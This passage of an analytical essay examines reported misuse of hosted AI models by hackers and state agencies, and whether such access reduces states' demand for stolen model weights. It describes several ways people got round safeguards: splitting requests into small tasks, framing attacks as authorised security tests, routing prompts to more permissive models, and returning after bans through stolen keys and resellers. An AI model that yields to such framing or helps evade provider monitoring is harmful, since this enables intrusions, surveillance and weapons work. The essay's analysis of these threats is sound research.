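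The May report also covers PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones that sent a description of the victim's screen to Gemini and received instructions for where to tap or swipe. It could therefore operate a phone without a person choosing each step. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it and did not link the malware to a state.

By September 2026, criminals were using agents to run whole campaigns. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, who said that every hacking group now probably used AI "in some capacity" and had benefited from it. His remark covers everything from translation to agents, so it doesn't show how many groups had automated their attacks. In one case Google investigated, a financially motivated hacker planned, built and launched a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. According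 to CyberInsider, a security news site, the hacker obtained thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. The attack was fast because agents combined established methods and fixed their own errors.

The state-linked example in the September findings was less advanced. Google saw only attempts by a Chinese espionage group to build an agent that would study a target, reason about what to do next, and search for open services. Google also said it had not seen anyone run a system that found zero-days and used them against real targets without human help.

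GTG-10007, which Anthropic described two days later, came close. It found apparent zero-days automatically and attacked real organisations. But Anthropic describes the research and the attacks as separate workflows, and the group added the new exploits to its private collection. Anthropic could also see this work in Claude's records, whereas Google could not.

### The automated attack reported in November 2026

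Google published its latest update on 16 November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the update's main case, a system of several AI agents that Google named "exploit_agent". The system watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaws they fixed, wrote exploits and launched them automatically. Stolen data on one of the hackers' servers indicated that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

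Google believes this was the first attack in which AI handled every stage of the intrusion without a person taking part. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* cites Politico's observation that hackers using AI had often needed skilled people to guide the tools or correct their mistakes. People still built this system and gave it access to the models, but unlike GTG-1002's operators a year earlier, they didn't have to approve each attack.

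The software's makers had already fixed the flaws, and the attack depended on reaching websites before their operators installed the updates. That is easier than finding a zero-day, so the attack doesn't amount to the autonomous zero-day system that Google had looked for in September. It does, however, remove people from the process of turning a newly announced flaw into an intrusion.

Google did not tie the attack to any state or named group. It described the hackers as Russian-speaking based on comments in their code. The French media and education sites they targeted could fit a political motive, but the system also removed other hackers' hidden access from the websites it broke into. That is more typical of criminals competing for the same victims than of spies trying to stay unnoticed. The case shows the technology's capabilities but isn't evidence of Russian state activity.

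The same report describes a China-nexus group that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Otto doesn't identify the group, so it's unclear whether it is the one whose attempts Google had described in September. Google also saw hackers use free agent tools against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia. These tools are made for authorised security testing, and anyone can download them. A state can therefore automate intrusions without building everything itself, but it still needs a capable model to run the tools.

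Google found that the automated tools were faster but less stealthy and left many traces for investigators, which is a drawback for espionage. AI-written exploits can also be unreliable. After the makers of PHP, software used by many websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably written by AI.

### The models behind the intrusions

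The hackers in Anthropic's September 2026 cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which were available to ordinary customers. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. It says the safeguards on these two models greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.

The safeguards are only one possible reason. Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, so it was not available for the first four months of the period. Hackers may also have had trouble getting access, or found the other models good enough. The thefts by GTG-20006 and the vulnerability research by GTG-10007 did not require Anthropic's strongest models, so their results are a minimum estimate of what state-linked hackers could do with the best AI available by August 2026.

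For GTG-1002, Anthropic names Claude Code but not the model it ran on. In Google's cases, UNC2814 used Gemini, the criminals with the zero-day probably used another company's model, and exploit_agent combined frontier models with others that the hackers ran themselves. exploit_agent included a file showing where to enter API keys, the codes that give software access to a hosted service, so at least part of the system probably depended on hosted models. This combination let the hackers use a hosted model where they needed one and keep other work on their own machines. Nothing in Otto's account suggests that any of the weights were stolen.

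### What changed between 2024 and 2026

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had seen no significant attack that used their models. By the end of 2026, Anthropic had confirmed successful intrusions at technology companies and government agencies, and documented large thefts of email, identity records and military technology. OpenAI's early judgement that a model gave hackers only limited, incremental help is no longer true of the strongest cases.

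The greatest change was that AI did more of the work. The five groups of 2024 asked models questions and carried out the attacks themselves. GTG-1002's operators chose targets and approved Claude's proposals. GTG-20006 automated the maintenance of its own tools, and exploit_agent no longer needed approval for each attack. One person could therefore supervise more operations, and campaigns were less limited by how many skilled hackers a group had.

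The use of models to research vulnerabilities changed too. In 2024, North Korea's Emerald Sleet used a model to understand published flaws. By 2026, GTG-10007 was using Claude to find unreported ones. Otto notes that Google counted 22 zero-days in use by hackers in August 2026. Earlier that year the count was 11 a month, and in 2025 it averaged eight a month. The rise is consistent with AI making such flaws easier to find, but the count doesn't show how many AI helped find, and better detection could also have raised it.

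Other parts of hacking changed less. Martin points out that phishing, stolen passwords, exposed services and software flaws were still central to the successful attacks in Anthropic's report. AI made these methods faster and cheaper to use at scale. A well-defended organisation can still use some of the same defences, but it has less time to react.

The companies' reports don't clearly show when hackers began automating their operations. In February 2026, Google wrote that hackers were only beginning to show interest in building agents for work on malware and other tools, but Anthropic had described GTG-1002 three months earlier. Google may have accurately reported what it could see while the most advanced group was using a competitor's model. Other automated operations may have begun well before anyone reported them, especially if they used models outside the major American companies' control.

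These changes make both hosted access and a stolen copy more valuable to a state deciding whether to steal a model. The successful intrusions show that hosted access was often sufficient for the work, but not how much more the same groups would have attempted with their own copy.

Anthropic found that by 2026 the way of working it first saw in GTG-1002 had spread beyond state-linked hackers to every type of hacker it investigated, including criminals and lone activists. In one case, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack political parties, media organisations and think tanks in Europe, and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The activist worked entirely through stolen API keys.

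## The case that hosted access reduces the demand for stolen weights

The hackers who used Claude to steal drone technology and search for zero-days did not have its weights. This suggests that hosted access like theirs makes stealing weights less attractive, since a state gains less from a copy of a model it can already use. Only some of the premises of this argument come from published arguments about stolen weights.

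| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Hosted access is cheap and needs no chips | Inference from prices and the misuse reports |
| A stolen copy loses value as better models appear | Nevo, speaking of an economic race between countries |
| A state with useful access gains less from a copy | Inference, though RAND reasons similarly about how well to protect a model |
| A copy brings little profit or research insight | Banerjee |
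| A thief may get only one chance, and exposure would be diplomatically costly | Banerjee |
| Banned users get back in | Individual cases from Anthropic and Google |

### What an account already gives a state

Hosted access costs a government almost nothing. ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month per user, according to 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview that Google's John Hultquist gave to the Financial Times. Anthropic found an Iranian hacker using free accounts to build malware and phishing pages. The provider also supplies the chips that run the model, while someone who stole the weights would have to find their own.

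Upgrades also arrive quickly. The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report cover about nine months and involve four successive versions of its Opus model (4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5). A state that had stolen Opus 4.6 would have needed three more thefts to keep up.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly a stolen copy could lose its advantage. Suppose bans and refusals deprive a hacking group of a fifth of what it would get from unrestricted use of a model, so hosted access is worth 0.8 when a stolen copy is worth 1. If each release makes the hosted model 20% more useful, hosted access is worth 0.96 after one release and about 1.15 after two, which is more than the copy. If the restrictions remove half the model's value, hosted access takes four releases to overtake the copy. But if the provider reliably blocks a task, hosted access is worth nothing for that task however good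 the model becomes, and the copy keeps its advantage.

A system built with hosted access can also keep working after the provider bans the user. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to design a phone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on the service's own computers with a local model. Anthropic says its ban stopped the design work but did not affect the system itself. The service needed a strong model only while the consultant was building the system.

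In China, users whom Anthropic links to a local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on overseas dissidents, and turned the procedure into a manual for the rest of the bureau. An office like this would gain little from running the same model on its own servers, unless it needed more secrecy or the model often refused its requests. This is an inference, because the misuse reports describe what people did with their accounts, not whether they would have preferred their own copy of the model.

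### Banerjee's doubts about the value of a copy

Banerjee lists reasons for stealing weights and finds several weak. He dictated the post in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, so it is more a set of ideas than a worked-out case.

He doubts that a state could profit from selling public access, and he argues that stolen weights would teach a thief little about AI research beyond the model's architecture. He allows that a model trained on the developer's internal documents might reveal trade secrets when asked, but one reader replied that current models' training data probably doesn't include such secrets. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's methods too, which would make the whole break-in more valuable but the weights a smaller part of the gain.

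A thief could also sell the stolen weights to another government. Banerjee suggests that a buyer might pay more than $100 million for them but doubts that they are worth much, partly because open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind.

These doubts concern money and research, not the surveillance or weapons work that a copy without safeguards might allow. He also sees "decent value" in stealing an unreleased model that could speed up the thief's own AI research. He doesn't compare a stolen copy with a hosted account, but his interest in unreleased models suggests he thinks a model already on sale is less worth stealing.

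His remaining points are that a state may get only one chance to steal the weights and would face diplomatic consequences if exposed. These make theft riskier but don't make the stolen weights less useful.

If a state has only one chance to steal weights, hosted access gives it a reason to wait. Models keep improving, so the state would do better to save its attempt for a more valuable model, and it loses little by waiting if it can use current models through accounts. However, a state that is waiting still wants the weights. Waiting makes less sense if developers' defences are improving quickly, or if a thief would have many chances, as Banerjee suspects.

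### Returning after a ban

The argument depends on state-linked users keeping their hosted access. Providers ban the ones they catch, so the argument holds only if banned users can get back in without much trouble.

The clearest example is a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Many were virologists connected with civilian or military institutions, and they worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks that hid the traffic's origin, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention,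 meaning the provider does not store customers' prompts.

Hackers can also prepare for bans. The Chinese group UNC6201 tried to use a free script from the internet that supposedly registers a premium account, gets past the CAPTCHA and text-message checks, and immediately cancels the subscription. Google says that methods like this give hackers large-scale access to the better models while protecting their work from bans.

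Companies do the same on a larger scale. People working for Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to get answers from Claude for training the company's own models. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the users quickly moved to a second pool.

These cases show that determined users can return after a ban, but not how many do. A provider can't easily tell whether a banned user has given up or come back unnoticed.

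### The trade in stolen keys and accounts

Users can also steal someone else's access or buy it from a thief. Thieves look for API keys and for session tokens, the data a website uses to recognise someone who has logged in. *Signing in without actually signing in*, a study by the login software company Okta, explains that a thief who copies a key or token can often use the account without a password. Criminals collect them with malware called infostealers and sell them in bundles on forums and messaging platforms. Other thieves search public code, apps and websites for keys that developers left there by mistake.

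A stolen key lets a hacker run a model at the key owner's expense and under the owner's name. Anthropic found that affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* mentions an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud.

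Many stolen keys pass through brokers to reseller networks, which sell access to hosted models through fake, shared or stolen accounts. In China, these services are often called transfer stations. A reseller runs a server between its customers and the provider, sends their requests through its stock of accounts, and replaces keys as they run out. A ban on one account may therefore cause the customer little or no interruption. The platform for life scientists got some of its access to Claude from such resellers.

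Resellers have many customers in China, where people often cannot buy American models directly because either China blocks them or the providers don't offer them there. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* found discounts of 70 to 90% on subscription prices. Anthropic tightened its rules in September 2025 to stop subsidiaries from offering its services in places such as China, but Okta found that the market was still thriving, partly because of fraudulent registrations.

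Buying from a reseller has its own risks. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Other resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training. An intelligence service that used such a reseller could expose its prompts to the reseller and anyone who buys conversations from it, as well as to the model's provider.

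### What the rise in prices shows

Average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), a news report on Google's September findings. Prices could have risen because more people wanted access, because stolen accounts became harder to get, or both.

Google's findings point mainly to demand. Google says underground demand for logins to Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools has risen sharply, and it connects the thefts with the high cost of premium access. The models also improved during the year, so part of the increase may reflect a higher price for a better product.

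Supply may also have tightened, since Anthropic can now require suspicious users to verify their identity and bans those who fail. But thieves were looking for logins in more places. Mitchell says some infostealers had begun to search the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain unprotected API keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a criminal group, UNC6780, that collects logins to AI tools and sells them to other criminals. If thieves were collecting more logins while prices rose, demand probably grew faster than supply.

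When prices rise, higher sales normally suggest stronger demand, while lower sales suggest tighter supply. Mitchell gives no sales figures, and account bans would make them hard to interpret. If providers close accounts sooner, each customer must buy more accounts to do the same work, so stricter enforcement could raise both prices and sales.

Comparing resale prices with official prices is a better guide to whether states can still get access. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, Google's researchers found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on sale at up to 97% off. At that discount, a $200 subscription would cost $6. If accounts were scarce, buyers in Russia or China who can't subscribe lawfully should be willing to pay more than the official price. The discounts suggest that accounts are plentiful, although they also reflect the risk that an account will stop working or turn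 out to be fake.

Some sellers offer "guaranteed access", meaning they will replace a login for free if the provider bans the account. Bans must be common enough that buyers want this guarantee, but sellers must still be able to afford the replacements.

These sums are trivial for a government, and even if prices doubled several more times, the cost would not lead an intelligence service to steal weights. Tighter supply would matter only if working accounts became hard to find or were closed too quickly to be useful. The price rise is good evidence that many people want hosted access, but little evidence that states are losing it.

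### Monitoring and refusals after a return

The main objection to the whole argument is that a hacker who opens a new account after a ban is still using a hosted model. The provider can usually see the prompts, and the model's safeguards still apply, so the new account lets the hacker do only what the provider allows or fails to notice.

Staff of Iranian state propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran. They then repeatedly mentioned their location, employer and job, which helped Anthropic identify the institutions. A stolen key would have disguised the account better, but it would not have hidden what they typed. Zero data retention hides some of what users type from the provider, which leaves gaps in monitoring.

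Refusals can also make an account much less useful. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities through distillation but gave up after Fable's safeguards interfered. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The platform for life scientists also changed models, automatically using more permissive ones for prompts that Claude would probably refuse.

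Safeguards are less effective when users disguise what they are doing. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian hacker with the free accounts, but Anthropic says Claude refused less consistently when the hacker split the work into smaller tasks. In one of the Chinese surveillance cases, Claude refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, then gave the user guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

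Hosted access most clearly reduces the demand for stolen weights when the work gets through the provider's safeguards and the state is willing to let a foreign company see it. This includes most of the phishing, translation and coding in the misuse reports, and much of the work of breaking into networks. Opening more accounts doesn't help much with work that providers reliably block or that a state must keep secret.

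At least one group may have deliberately avoided monitoring without having to steal a closed model. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that Google linked UNC6508, an allegedly Chinese group, to suspected activity in which hackers ran open-weight models inside victims' cloud accounts. This kept their prompts away from the companies that monitor hosted models.

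## The case that hosted use points to a demand for stolen weights

The misuse reports can also be read the opposite way, as evidence of demand for stolen weights, because hackers who return after a ban are still monitored. By using a hosted model, a state learns how valuable the model is, but it also gives a foreign company a growing record of its work. On this reading, the heaviest users have the strongest reasons to want their own copy of the weights.

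### What use teaches a state about a model's worth

Suppose an unrestricted copy of a model would be worth V to an agency, and a hosted account gives it a share s of that value. A copy would then add V × (1 − s), before the cost of running it. An agency that has never used the model has to guess both V and s.

In an invented example, the agency might first guess that V is 10 and s is 50%, so a copy would add 5. After a year of use, it might conclude that V is 40 and that the account provides 80% of it. A copy would now add 8, even though the account turned out better than the agency expected. If the account provided 90%, a copy would add only 4. Use therefore raises demand only if the agency's estimate of V grows by a larger factor than the share unavailable through the account shrinks.

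Some agencies have learned from experience that V is large. According to Anthropic, a Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Experience can also disappoint, as GTG-1002 found when Claude invented credentials.

A state can form a high opinion of a model without using it. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports on an article by Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He was warning about threats to China's infrastructure and did not say that his ministry had used either model. Anthropic doesn't offer Mythos to the general public, so he may have relied on published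 information. A state with no accounts might therefore value the weights as highly as a state that uses the hosted models.

### What providers learn about their users

The main drawback of hosted access is exposure, and one ChatGPT account shows how much a user can reveal. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party and foreign politicians.

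OpenAI learned from these requests that the campaigns employed 300 people in the user's province and that other provinces had similar teams. The user referred to more than 100 tactics. In one case, operators posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. In another, they forged documents from a US county court to try to get a social media platform to remove content. The user also revealed that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them received over 300 shares or comments.

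OpenAI could not verify everything, but it matched several claims to public posts and to a website it had already linked to a Chinese influence campaign. The user had only wanted help with wording, but had revealed details from inside a secret programme to an American company, which then published its findings.

Military users have also revealed plans. Anthropic banned a Chinese defence researcher linked to the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences who was using Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, Patriot missile batteries and major air bases. In northern Yemen, a group developing guided weapons test-fired a rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had failed. A procurement manager in Moscow had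 Claude write briefings on how to route European goods through other countries to evade trade controls.

Providers pass on some of what they learn. Anthropic shared information about the Yemeni group with public and private partners, and told government authorities about an Iranian user who was compiling handbooks for targeting US naval forces. Anthropic's report says that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets that contain valuable defensive information", and that AI companies can see threats that governments cannot.

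Exposure matters most to groups that work hard to stay hidden. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes an espionage group called SilkParasite that uses AI to support its operations. The security firm Bitdefender found that the group regularly changes its servers, encryption material and file names between deployments, which makes its attacks harder to connect. If such a group developed its tools on a hosted model, the history of a single account could let the provider connect the attacks.

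A state with its own copy of the weights would send no prompts to a foreign company, but it would still leave traces on victims' computers and on the servers it used for attacks. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor group that scanned and broke into American networks from 2018 to 2026. The US Justice Department seized the web domains behind the group's scanning and relay systems in August 2026. The group had built its scanner years before hackers could give such work to AI agents, so a private model would not have protected it from this kind of discovery.

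Some spies accept exposure to a provider anyway, as GTG-20006 did when it used Claude to analyse stolen drone technology.

### Bans, refusals and the risk of a cutoff

Users who are banned in the middle of an operation may have to stop work, find new access and avoid the habits that let the provider identify them. Anthropic says that in each of its weapons cases, banning every account it could link to the case shut down the whole operation. However, the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that worked offline, so it could continue part of its work. If the group had held the weights, Anthropic could not have interrupted its use of the model.

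Refusals can do very little to hinder an operation. In October 2025, the Chinese law enforcement user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. By the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which its operators had apparently launched without ChatGPT. People can plan such a campaign themselves or ask another model, so the refusal created little reason to steal model weights.

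Refusals mattered more in a case involving bird flu. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that they gave mainly clerical help, much less than a more capable model would have given. It does not claim that the researcher intended harm. But a state that wanted to do such work could gain a lot from a strong model whose safeguards it had removed.

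A wider cutoff is also possible in a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve users in China, so people there get in through VPNs, resellers and false identities. A Chinese agency's access therefore depends on gaps that American companies want to close, and in a war over Taiwan the US government would have a strong reason to help close them. The defence researcher's project shows the problem, because no army could count on an American company to keep helping it plan attacks on Patriot batteries.

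The more work a state moves to a foreign hosted model, the more it would lose if it were cut off, even if it can currently get a new account after every ban. An intelligence office that had replaced most of its analysts with the model, for example, couldn't quickly rehire them. A stolen copy would keep working for as long as the state had the chips and electricity to run it.

This is the strongest argument for expecting demand to grow with use, but so far it is a forecast. The published cases involve bans on particular users, who in many cases found another way to get access. They don't show how a state would respond if it lost all its accounts at once.

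### Retraining and closed networks

Intelligence services and armies keep some of their data on networks that aren't connected to the internet, where a hosted model can't reach it. Someone who has the weights can install the model on such a network and train it further on secret material, such as intercepted messages or the source code of a target's software, without showing that material to anyone outside.

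The defence researcher's software suggests that this need is real. The researcher used Claude to write and improve the software, but connected it to another model running on the researcher's internal network, so the finished product didn't depend on Claude. Anthropic doesn't identify the other model, but nothing in its account suggests it was stolen.

Some military equipment needs a model that runs without a network connection. A team of Russia-based freelancers used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones, including a small language model that would run on each drone and control when the drone attacked. A leading hosted model would be far too large for a drone's computer, so stealing its weights would not directly meet this need, though they might help engineers train a smaller model.

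The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that the Chinese military already uses American open-source models and would probably use stolen ones too. Stolen models could help hackers find zero-days or attack critical infrastructure. An internal model built to automate AI research might be even more valuable, because it could help Chinese developers create their next models. These uses are plausible, but the article is making a case for better security, and a list of possible uses doesn't show that China has decided the weights are worth stealing.

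### Nevo's account of why states would want weights

Sella Nevo gave a similar list of motives, starting with money, in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris in August 2024. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Once someone has the weights, generating 1,000 tokens, or fragments of text, usually costs less than half a cent. Nevo concluded that a thief would save at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more counting talent and infrastructure.

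His other reasons concern what a state could do with the model. He expected AI to become very useful for national security and worried most about its use in biological weapons. He also mentioned that a state could escape monitoring and guardrails, and could gain years on other countries.

Nevo was explaining why developers should protect weights, so he mostly compared stealing a model with having to train one. Demand for stolen weights depends instead on how stealing a model compares with the access a state already has. The last two columns of this table apply that comparison to his reasons.

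| Nevo's reason | What a copy adds to a hosted account | What it adds to an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the cost of training | Little, because the provider has already paid for the training | Little, for the same reason |
| Escaping monitoring | Privacy from the provider | Nothing |
| Removing guardrails | Work that the provider would block | Nothing, except any extra ability |
| Using AI for national security | A lot, if the work is secret or the provider refuses it | Only the stolen model's extra ability |
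| Gaining years on other countries | Control over the model, but no upgrades | However far the stolen model is ahead |

Nevo's financial argument is therefore much weaker for a state that only wants to use a model than for one that wants to build its own AI industry and would otherwise have to train a comparable model. Avoiding monitoring and guardrails is a better reason for a state to want its own copy of a model instead of a hosted account, but it isn't a reason to prefer a stolen model to an open-weight one.

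Nevo also said that some Russian and Chinese hacking groups have goals, such as stealing commercial secrets, that matter more to their governments than the embarrassment of being caught. If those governments see weights as another commercial secret, the diplomatic damage that Banerjee had in mind may not deter them much.

Some evidence suggests that China wants more than accounts on hosted models. The Washington Times (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, claims hackers linked to China are stepping up espionage against technology firms "to steal the AI capabilities" that China can't build fast enough. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and "AI capabilities" could mean code, research or chip designs as well as weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six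 Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Those companies want their own models to have the American models' abilities, but distillation lets them get some of those abilities without stealing the weights.

### Evidence that users prefer local models

The same Chinese law enforcement account provides the most direct evidence of what state-linked users prefer. The user's reports described systematic use of AI to monitor and profile people, translate, create content and write internal documents. According to OpenAI, this work seemed to rely mainly on open-weight models that the teams ran locally, most of them Chinese. OpenAI could not confirm a claim in one monthly report that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a model for recognising objects in images.

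The user's reports don't show why the teams chose local models. The teams may have wanted secrecy, but price, government policy or difficulty reaching American services could also explain the choice. The user also asked ChatGPT to edit reports about these secret operations, although a local model could probably have done it. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better, or perhaps the user was careless. An official who just wants to finish a report may worry much less about exposure than the senior officials who would decide whether to steal a model.

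Four months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two other groups of Chinese operators, who used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on China and use ChatGPT. The first group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. Its members posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and make comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They also asked for code to automate their logins to social media accounts. The second group made cartoons and comments attacking US tariffs and technology policy, and its prompts contained terms typical of China's public security system.

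OpenAI noted the irony of using American AI for propaganda about American AI, but said it could not determine why the operators had done so. A private copy of ChatGPT might appeal to them if they thought it was better than the local models, but if they used it because it was convenient, they would have little use for a huge file of weights that they had to run themselves.

These cases apply only partly to hacking. Influence operators publish what the model writes, and a less capable model can write a short comment. Hackers may reveal stolen passwords, unreleased malware and future targets in their prompts, so they have more reason to want privacy. But they also have more use for the strongest model available, which may lead them to choose a hosted one. The people in OpenAI's cases seem to have been police officers and contractors, whose rules and budgets may differ from those of a foreign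 intelligence service.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated hacking groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and malware development, according to OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. The researchers could not always identify the model, but said that DeepSeek's models were popular for their performance and because users could customise them. Causes other than AI may have contributed to the increase.

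According to CybersecAsia, a security news site, TeamT5 also found that Western models were still highly sought after, but that hackers needed considerably more effort to get past their safeguards. This supports the idea that refusals make hosted access less valuable. However, the hackers also passed over Kimi K3, a more capable Chinese model, because it cost too much to use widely. For large numbers of routine attacks, they preferred a cheaper model that was good enough. A stolen American model that was expensive to run would have the same disadvantage.

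### Getting a private model without theft

The main argument against a demand for stolen weights is that a state can lawfully get a private, local model. If the state runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it gets the same privacy, protection from bans and freedom to retrain as it would with a stolen one, without a break-in or the risk of being caught stealing.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers getting past the limits of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, with simple tricks such as claiming to be protecting a company. Outsiders have few ways to stop hackers who use GLM-5.2, whereas OpenAI can ban a hacker it catches using ChatGPT. Open-weight models are also becoming stronger. By August 2026, the developer of the next version, GLM-5.3, considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed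 releasing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Chinese agencies can also use models hosted by Chinese companies. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers*, points out that Chinese law requires companies to support intelligence work and protect its secrets. He expected a capable Chinese model to make hacking easier and to leave Google's analysts with less visibility into Chinese groups. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal misuse of their products. A Chinese agency can therefore escape American monitoring without running a model itself. Russia or Iran would still have to either trust a Chinese company with its prompts or download the weights.

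An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 shows how little investigators may learn without a provider's records. Lee reports that a system of up to eight AI agents spent four days mapping 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security firm that analysed the attack, could not determine which model the agents used. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the operation an authorised security test. They may have used a hosted model or one they ran themselves, so the case doesn't show that they needed private weights.

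The reply does not remove every reason for theft. Suppose an agency has a task so secret that it can't use a foreign hosted model at all. If an open-weight model is worth 70 to it for that task and a stolen model would be worth 100, the theft would add 30. Comparing the stolen model only with the hosted one would put the gain at 100, because the agency can't use the hosted one for this task. The need for secrecy explains why the agency wants a local model, but it has a reason to steal one only if the stolen model is more capable than the open-weight model.

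## The case that the reports say little about theft

A sceptic would say the misuse reports support neither of the opposite conclusions drawn from them so far, that hosted access gives states most of what they want from a model or that it leaves them wanting their own copy. Hackers have good reasons to use a cheap and capable tool whether or not their governments want a stolen copy. The published cases also cover an unrepresentative set of users, many of whom may have no part in deciding whether to steal weights.

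### What providers see and publish

A provider can only report the users it catches, and careful users are harder to catch. The French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations used stolen API keys for a month. According to Anthropic, the activist's software rotated between the keys so that the attack traffic blended in with the legitimate owners' traffic. Anthropic still found the activist, but an intelligence service could rotate stolen keys more carefully. The groups in the reports are therefore probably less careful, on average, than the groups that nobody has found.

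A suspicious account may also have several users. Anthropic found one that had been used to write a grant application for a state-associated laboratory to study orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour on the grant application. An investigator who assumed the account had a single user would have attributed the other customers' requests to the laboratory.

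Companies then publish only a selection of cases, and Martin points out that Anthropic's September 2026 report gives no broader figures on the scale of the misuse the company detects. Outsiders can't tell whether GTG-20006 was one of three such groups or one of a hundred. One of the report's few wider counts, in its biology section, is much less dramatic than the individual cases. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

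Publishing can also hurt a company's reputation. A report shows that the company catches hackers, but it also ties its product to their crimes. Martin quotes David Agranovich, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council who now works on security at Google. He complained that some news coverage would focus on Claude's part in the harm and leave out that the public only knew about it because Anthropic had investigated. He warned that if nobody encourages or requires companies to share such findings, "they'll stop". A fall in published cases might then reflect companies' fear of bad publicity rather than less misuse.

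AI companies also have other reasons to publish, especially about China. Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026) describes a blog post in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities and also argued for export controls on chips. Anthropic's support for export controls gives it a reason to publicise Chinese cases in particular, though that doesn't make the accusation false.

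Outsiders can check some reports more than others. Martin credits Anthropic with publishing technical details that security teams can look for on their own networks. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked part of a copying campaign to people associated with Moonshot, a Chinese AI company.

### Who would carry out a theft

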